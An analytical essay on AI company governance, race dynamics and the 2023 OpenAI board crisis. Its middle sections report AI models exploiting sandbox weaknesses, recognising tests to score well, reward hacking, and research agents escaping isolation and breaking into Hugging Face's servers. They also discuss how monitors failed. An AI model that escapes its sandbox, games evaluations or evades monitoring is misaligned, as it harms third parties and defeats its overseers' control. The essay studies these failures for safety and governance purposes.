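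Rivals add to the effect of a published safety method when they copy it, whereas they reduce the effect of a delay by filling the gap in the market. Suppose a company accounts for 30% of all AI use and finds a method that prevents 30 units of harm among its own customers. If it publishes the method and rivals adopt it for half of the remaining use, they prevent another 35 units. The total is 65 units, more than twice the direct effect, so r is about −1.2. Someone else might have found the method a year later, so the company may deserve credit for only a year of the benefit. By contrast, publishing a method that makes models more capable speeds everyone up, and keeping it secret helps only until a rival finds it or hires someone who knows it.

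### The estimate of two to three days

A company that delays a training run can also make up much of the lost time itself. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, gave a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

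The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, which calculates how much later a given level of capability arrives under a policy than without it. The median is the middle of a range of possible results. Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but did not stop its other research, so it may make up much of the lost time itself, without any help from rivals. The percentage therefore doesn't imply an r of roughly 0.94.

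Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving its models. If that rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen those delays considerably, to about two months and three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive 37 days later with the 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The delays aren't longer because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

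A repeated wait does more than a single postponement because it slows every round of improvement, and each round contributes to the next. These numbers are very uncertain, and they depend on one group's model of a process nobody has observed from start to finish. They also measure only the time gained, not what people do with it. Anthropic said the postponement was meant to improve alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend) and the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model). If the six weeks prevented a theft of the weights, they would be worth far more than three days.

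### The September 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the companies said that competition was the problem, as one would expect if it were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in suggested to him that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

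He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

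Sam Altman of OpenAI responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

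Amodei and Altman work under guardians of their companies' missions, while Musk and Hassabis do not, yet all four gave nearly the same answer. This suggests that they were responding to a situation they shared, which gives some support to the determinist view that AI would take the same course whoever controlled the companies.

But agreeing was easy, and they promised different things. Amodei and Altman each accepted a specific obligation, while Musk's three words committed him to nothing. Not every company head agreed that AI needed slowing, either. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed when OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' statement in July. He argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Zuckerberg faces much the same competition as the others, and he has enough votes at Meta to act on his own opinion.

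Acting on the agreement was harder. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. According to Grech, Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and, two days after Amodei's essay, called its premise a "sick conspiracy". However, Amodei noted in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a White House accord had since recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

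### What a single company can still change

Amodei's second essay is partly a reply to determinism. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. A leading company can also change its rivals' behavior, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

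This is a plausible way for a norm to spread, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators within hours is a small example. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that it has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either well.

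Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling dangerous or important decisions and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This suggests that one party can start a change alone, but the sample probably overstates how often that works, since rules that one party tried and everyone else ignored are much less likely to be remembered.

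Another reply is that superintelligence will arrive whoever controls the companies, but that its timing matters. Researchers at the AI Futures Project believe that people can slow it down but not prevent it altogether, and they have proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that today's models are strong enough for this.

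A single company is unlikely to gain that much time. Gould and Bostock calculate that Amodei's proposed waiting periods would not gain a year or two, and Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so the group thinks reducing the risk that far probably requires an international agreement.

Coordination is the most direct answer to the replacement argument, because r falls when rivals also hold back. Having few companies to persuade helps. Before the September statements, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation, and all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). They disagreed about how large a role Washington should play.

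OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible limit is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), three forecasters judge that this would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game it by training a very capable model that scores badly on the test.

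Any such agreement needs people at each company who will sign it and keep to it even when a rival seems to be cheating. The race model gives a reason to care most about the companies just behind the leader, because their willingness to overtake determines how careful the leader can be. In 2026, some of those companies have no mission guardian, and a single founder makes the decisions.

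## Does safety depend more on technical methods than on who is in charge?

Some people think safety depends more on technical methods than on who is in charge. Even if every frontier AI company agreed to slow down and did so, researchers would still have to work out how to make the next model safe. A board could order another month of testing and still not get a safe model if nobody knows how to build one.

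### The missing plan

Some of the best evidence that safety depends more on technical methods than on who is in charge comes from Anthropic's own staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but he wrote in a post reproduced by the computer scientist Cal Newport that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

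Hubinger was talking about future models. He called the risk from existing ones "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. In November 2025 he had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, under his username, evhub (2025), that most models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but that he was very worried about later ones. As an alignment researcher, he may overrate the importance of his field, but he has little to gain from saying that his employer lacks a plan. The company apparently lacks one even though it has a mission guardian.

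The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, was similarly pessimistic in July 2026. According to Rudaw, the panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, will follow instructions.

How much this limits a board depends on how hard the problem is. The invented company from the earlier examples might do either a little safety work on a model or a lot, with results like these:

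| State of the science | Chance of disaster after a little safety work | Chance after a lot | Reduction, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing methods easily suffice | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Existing methods work, but only with great effort | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| Nobody has a method that works | 50% | 48% | 2 |

When existing methods easily suffice, almost any board will produce a safe model. When they work only with great effort, it matters a lot who is in charge, because those people decide whether to fund the work. When nobody has a method, a board can't make the model safe, but it can still decline to build it. Even if rivals replaced nine-tenths of what the company withheld, refusing would cut the risk by 4.8 points, more than twice as much as the extra safety work would. Hubinger's remarks suggest that superintelligence is currently in this third case and today's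 models are in one of the first two.

### One company, several models

If methods matter more than control, the safety of a company's models should be able to change a lot while the same people run the company. This seems to have happened at Anthropic. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and tested whether several models would exploit the weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

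Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust throughout, and it sold shares to the public only after it had released Mythos 5.2, so its structure alone cannot explain a fall of more than 90%. The structure may still have helped, since a board that cared less about safety might not have paid anyone to run the test or fix the problems it revealed. Researchers would need results from the same test at companies with different structures to separate the effect of structure from that of technical methods.

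Anthropic reported, however, that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated low severity.

The low score for Mythos 5.2 may also be misleading, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered the possibility in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests.

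If a model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, it could score well by learning only to recognize tests. Suspecting a test 96% of the time, it would use outside credentials or files in about 1.6% of scenarios (4% × 39%), which is better than Mythos 5.2's score. Test recognition probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's score, because the institute's 96% comes from a different test and a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act on that. But directors who saw only the scores could not rule it out as the full explanation. They would need better testing methods to know how the model they were approving would behave outside tests.

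### Who gets the computing power

Developing better methods still depends on whoever allocates staff and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of aligning superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

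Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would not have covered computing power that the company acquired later. If OpenAI's total had then tripled twice, the promised amount would have been about 2% of the new total. Nobody knows whether the full amount would have produced a plan for aligning superintelligence, but if Fortune's account is right, managers slowed the work by refusing to supply the promised computing power. A nonprofit board responsible for OpenAI's mission formally controlled the company throughout, but this did not protect the team's access to computing power.

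OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes moving staff to security, safety and alignment and significantly increasing computing power for monitoring, but it gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the company now spends on safety. OpenAI also kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. The people in charge can also stop a release because of bad test results, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, according to Reuters.

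Paul Christiano, a prominent technical researcher, seems to think that control of an AI company is worth having. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce what he called a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026

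The break-in at Hugging Face had both technical and organizational causes. In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. To find out what they could do, it also gave them difficult cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Without anyone directing the individual steps, they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some broke into other organizations' systems to look for test answers.

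About 1,200 agents worked together through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

Staff had several chances to understand what was going on, as the accounts by OpenAI, Axios and Fortune (2026) make clear:

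| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool had flagged suspicious activity, and responders had traced it to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
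| July 5 | Heavy activity by agents had knocked out a shared software service | The security team fixed known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced the day before that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data |
| July 19 and 20 | A security tool had flagged more unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and discovered that OpenAI's own agents were responsible |

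The main intrusion took place between July 11 and 13, after the tests had resumed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers did not understand the wider significance of the traffic they had seen in May until after an audit in July.

### What the engineers lacked and what the company neglected

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control, and OpenAI fell short on both. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability.

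The technical failure began in training. Some agents cheated on their tasks and received a reward anyway, which encouraged more cheating. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on. The agents also rarely gave up. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

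Most of the agents already had the answer. They wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did nothing for their test scores. A director could hardly have ordered OpenAI to correct this, because nobody there yet understood what the training was encouraging.

The organizational failure was that OpenAI did not use safeguards it already had. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

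OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company left these out because it wanted to measure what the model could do without them, but it could have monitored the test without spoiling the measurement.

OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions only people who worked for the company, including a team that saw something odd in May, staff on call in June, and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. It doesn't mention the board. Directors cannot answer security alerts, but they can insist on rules for the people who do. After the incident, OpenAI clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.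 The alert of June 27 was genuine, so if it had counted as severe enough, this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, but gave them six days and let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The account of what staff noticed in May, and why it went no further, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

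Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found four such incidents when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Control works differently at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and none of their arrangements prevented the problem. This suggests that the companies share causes, either in how they train models or in how they test them. These disclosures are weak evidence of which company was more careful, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents.

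### Misaligned models or a careless company?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, in September 2026, to the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, presents neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI, too, first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

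Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's emphasis on misalignment takes the blame off OpenAI. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They prefer corporate liability to a technical fix.

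They are right that people at OpenAI chose those conditions, but not every agent behaved the same way under them. OpenAI found some that read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join in. Tucker and colleagues warn against reading human intentions into such text, but the difference in behavior matters whatever its cause. If OpenAI had known how to make refusal the normal response, it could have prevented much of the damage under the same management. Liability would give a company a stronger reason to look for such a method, but it would still have to find one.

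Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. If loss of control needs all three, a company can prevent it by removing any one. In 2026 OpenAI could probably have removed the third with better isolation and monitoring, which was largely a matter of management and didn't require solving alignment. But the panel doubts that safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. A company would then have to align the model, which Hubinger sees no plan for yet, or decide not to build one so capable.

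Monitoring may already be getting harder. It works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, that this became less true of OpenAI's Astra-class models. Tomek Korbak had been working to identify the cause. OpenAI fired all three researchers shortly before the letter, alleging that they had mishandled confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). The researchers say they followed the company's working norms at the time. Either way, OpenAI's management ended Korbak's work on the problem there.

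## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed its chief executive?

OpenAI's managers answer to the chief executive, who answers to the directors. The directors have dismissed a chief executive once, when they removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### Five days in November 2023

On paper, the nonprofit's directors had almost complete power over OpenAI's for-profit company. Microsoft owned 49% of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. Fried and Reiter quote a warning to every investor that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. That mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities,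 for the benefit of all humanity.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board and helped run the company; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the independent directors made a majority.

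At noon on Friday, November 17, they told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. According to Lopatto's report for The Verge, Altman testified that he warned them that announcing this in a blog post would cause chaos. They told him it was too late to stop it. The board's statement, published by OpenAI (2023), said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company in protest.

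Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later attributed a similar remark to Toner in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

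On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

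On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat, which it later gave up.

### Why the directors acted

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Much of the early press coverage had instead described a clash between people who wanted to sell AI quickly and people who feared it. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate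 removal".

OpenAI published only this summary, and the new board had an interest in ending the dispute. But WilmerHale also found that the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman, which did little to clear him. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

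More details emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in 2026. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until, after a series of departures, most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

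Sutskever did raise a safety matter in the memo, accusing Altman of misrepresenting Kwon's opinion about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. Under questioning, he admitted he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

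Murati's testimony supports the complaint about honesty. She said Altman had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputes that he is dishonest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

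Toner has said the most about what the directors did not know. Fortune (2024) reported that, in a podcast that year, she denied that a technical advance had frightened them and accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. According to the Daily Journal, she testified at the trial that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. She had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. In Lopatto's account, she said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

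McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding. Nobody has shown that the directors acted to stop a particular dangerous model. They thought they could not rely on their main source of information, and without reliable information they could not oversee safety or anything else. The episode is therefore good evidence about whether the board could control its chief executive, but not about how it would have handled a risky release.

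### Why legal control was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for OpenAI without him. Staff were loyal to him and also had money at stake. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares, which the crisis put in doubt. The sale went through in February 2024, at nearly three times the previous year's valuation. Ignoring dilution, an employee could have sold shares worth $1 million at the earlier price for about $2.8 million. Money does not explain every signature, however. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

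Microsoft made the threat to leave credible. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had reportedly done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That was more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

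Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff made such a demand almost unnecessary. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider. Directors who held out might previously have believed that they were at least stopping work they could not oversee. The offer meant that about nine-tenths of the staff could have continued that work inside a company where no one was responsible for protecting the mission.

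The directors also failed to explain themselves properly, giving staff only one sentence about what Altman had done wrong. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

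The board also had no successor who could hold the company together. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but within three days she was demanding Altman's return. Shear came from outside and had no time to win anyone over. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI*, an analysis of Sutskever's testimony, that the dismissal failed because the board stayed silent and Murati refused to back the board, and that it would have succeeded if the directors had been open about their reasons from the start.

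That is plausible but far from certain. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and publishing it could have started a dispute over whether it was true. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without fully investigating or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

### What a better design could have fixed

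Some of these weaknesses would have been cheap to correct. Others came from OpenAI's dependence on people who could leave.

| Weakness | What could have helped | What would have remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The directors relied on Altman for information | Staff of their own, and direct reports from the safety teams | Managers could still hide things from both |
| They had checked little of the evidence | An independent inquiry before the vote | A longer inquiry might have leaked |
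| They gave almost no reasons | A detailed statement, ready on the day | Some evidence would have been confidential or disputed |
| They had no secure successor | A succession plan and a firm commitment from the candidate | Staff might still have preferred Altman |
| Employees stood to lose money | More pay in cash, or a vote after the share sale | Loyalty to Altman, and shares that staff had not sold |
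| Microsoft could hire everyone | A contract limiting recruitment by partners | Other companies could have hired them |

The first four changes would have cost little compared with OpenAI's spending on computing. After the review, the new board adopted some related measures, including a whistleblower hotline and more committees. Better information, a finished inquiry, a clear explanation and a committed successor might together have been enough, because they would have given many employees less reason to sign the letter.

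McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could appoint a few directors or observers at AI companies, and mention directors chosen by employees or safety organizations. In 2023, a government observer could have told staff and investors whether the board's complaint was serious. A director elected by employees could have warned the other directors that a revolt was likely, though that director might also have warned Altman.

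The last weakness is much harder to fix. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, so a restriction on Microsoft alone would probably have shifted the problem to another company. The only way a board can keep enough of its researchers is to give them a reason to stay.

### Is the episode evidence that structure is noise?

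People who think ownership and control make little difference can make a strong case from these events. OpenAI's directors had about as much legal power as a board can have, and they used it for a normal board task, dismissing a chief executive they no longer trusted. They still lost within five days to employees and a partner who had no vote on the board. The argument is that if legal control failed when the directors were willing to use it, it will matter even less when they are hesitant.

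The opposing reading is that the governance structure was sound but the board was badly run. The directors were few and inexperienced, and had prepared poorly. The size of the response also suggests that control of OpenAI mattered a great deal. Microsoft was ready to spend $29 billion, investors campaigned all weekend, and hundreds of people threatened to quit.

But the cost of the fight shows only how much the people involved valued control, and their reasons were largely commercial or personal. Nadella said a mass departure would be very bad for both companies. His $29 billion would have bought a leading research team, but it is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's models would have been safer under Altman, Murati or Shear.

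An abandoned plan to merge OpenAI with Anthropic is better evidence that control could have changed the industry. Sutskever testified that the remaining directors and Anthropic's leaders briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he opposed it, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that practical obstacles raised by Anthropic ended the talks. Toner has called his account untrue, according to thezvi. If he is even roughly right, four people came close to combining two of the leading companies, which would have removed a major competitor and changed who decided how to release both companies' models. This doesn't show whether the merger would have made AI safer.

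The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, which no investor had, but they could not make the removal last without the support of staff and Microsoft. The same power would probably be easier to use for a smaller decision. Delaying a model by a month, for example, would have given employees far less reason to resign and Microsoft less reason to hire them.

### Did the board achieve the opposite of what it wanted?

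Fried and Reiter consider the dismissal worse than a failure because it endangered investors and undermined the directors' own mission. In their account, the directors thought Altman was unsafe, but he stayed while they and some of the most safety-minded researchers left. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

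Removing Altman clearly weakened the board. It lost two of its three independent directors, and Altman returned having shown that the company would follow him. Any later director who considered challenging him would know that the last attempt had failed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", The Mendocino Voice reports. A year after the removal, OpenAI dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of AGI.

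The rest of the argument is weaker. It assumes that the directors acted for the sake of safety. WilmerHale denied this, and Fried and Reiter themselves treat it as uncertain, conceding that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. The weekend was very bad for investors, but no one has shown that they suffered a lasting loss, and the price of the share sale completed three months later suggests that they did not.

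It is also hard to know how many of the departures the dismissal caused. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and testified that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened his exit and Murati's. Safety-minded people had also left before the dismissal, including the founders of Anthropic. Those who leave do not stop working on safety, so another company may gain some of what OpenAI loses.

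The directors might have lost their influence even if they had not tried to dismiss Altman. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. If she had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, Altman's opponents could have lost their majority on the board without a public fight. Compared with that outcome, the directors may have lost little through the failed dismissal, and it gave outsiders a record of the directors' complaints that the public would otherwise probably never have seen.

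The board's loss of safety expertise was temporary, since Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano later joined. Fried and Reiter are right that guardians who use their power clumsily can end up weaker than before, but the evidence does not establish that the dismissal made OpenAI's models less safe.

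## What did OpenAI's restructuring change, and what can its safety committee stop?

About a year after Altman's return, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to drop the plan. The deal that followed in October 2025 removed the limits on investors' profits but let the nonprofit keep the power to choose the company's directors and to intervene on safety.

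### What investors gained

OpenAI, a nonprofit since 2015, set up a subsidiary in 2019 and capped its investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit had a claim on everything above the caps.

In autumn 2024, news emerged that OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on October 9. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated too. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

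OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025, replacing the capped profit rights with ordinary shares. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and the OpenAI Foundation received about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Whether the nonprofit got a good price for its claim depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. This example uses an invented figure and ignores later dilution.

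| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
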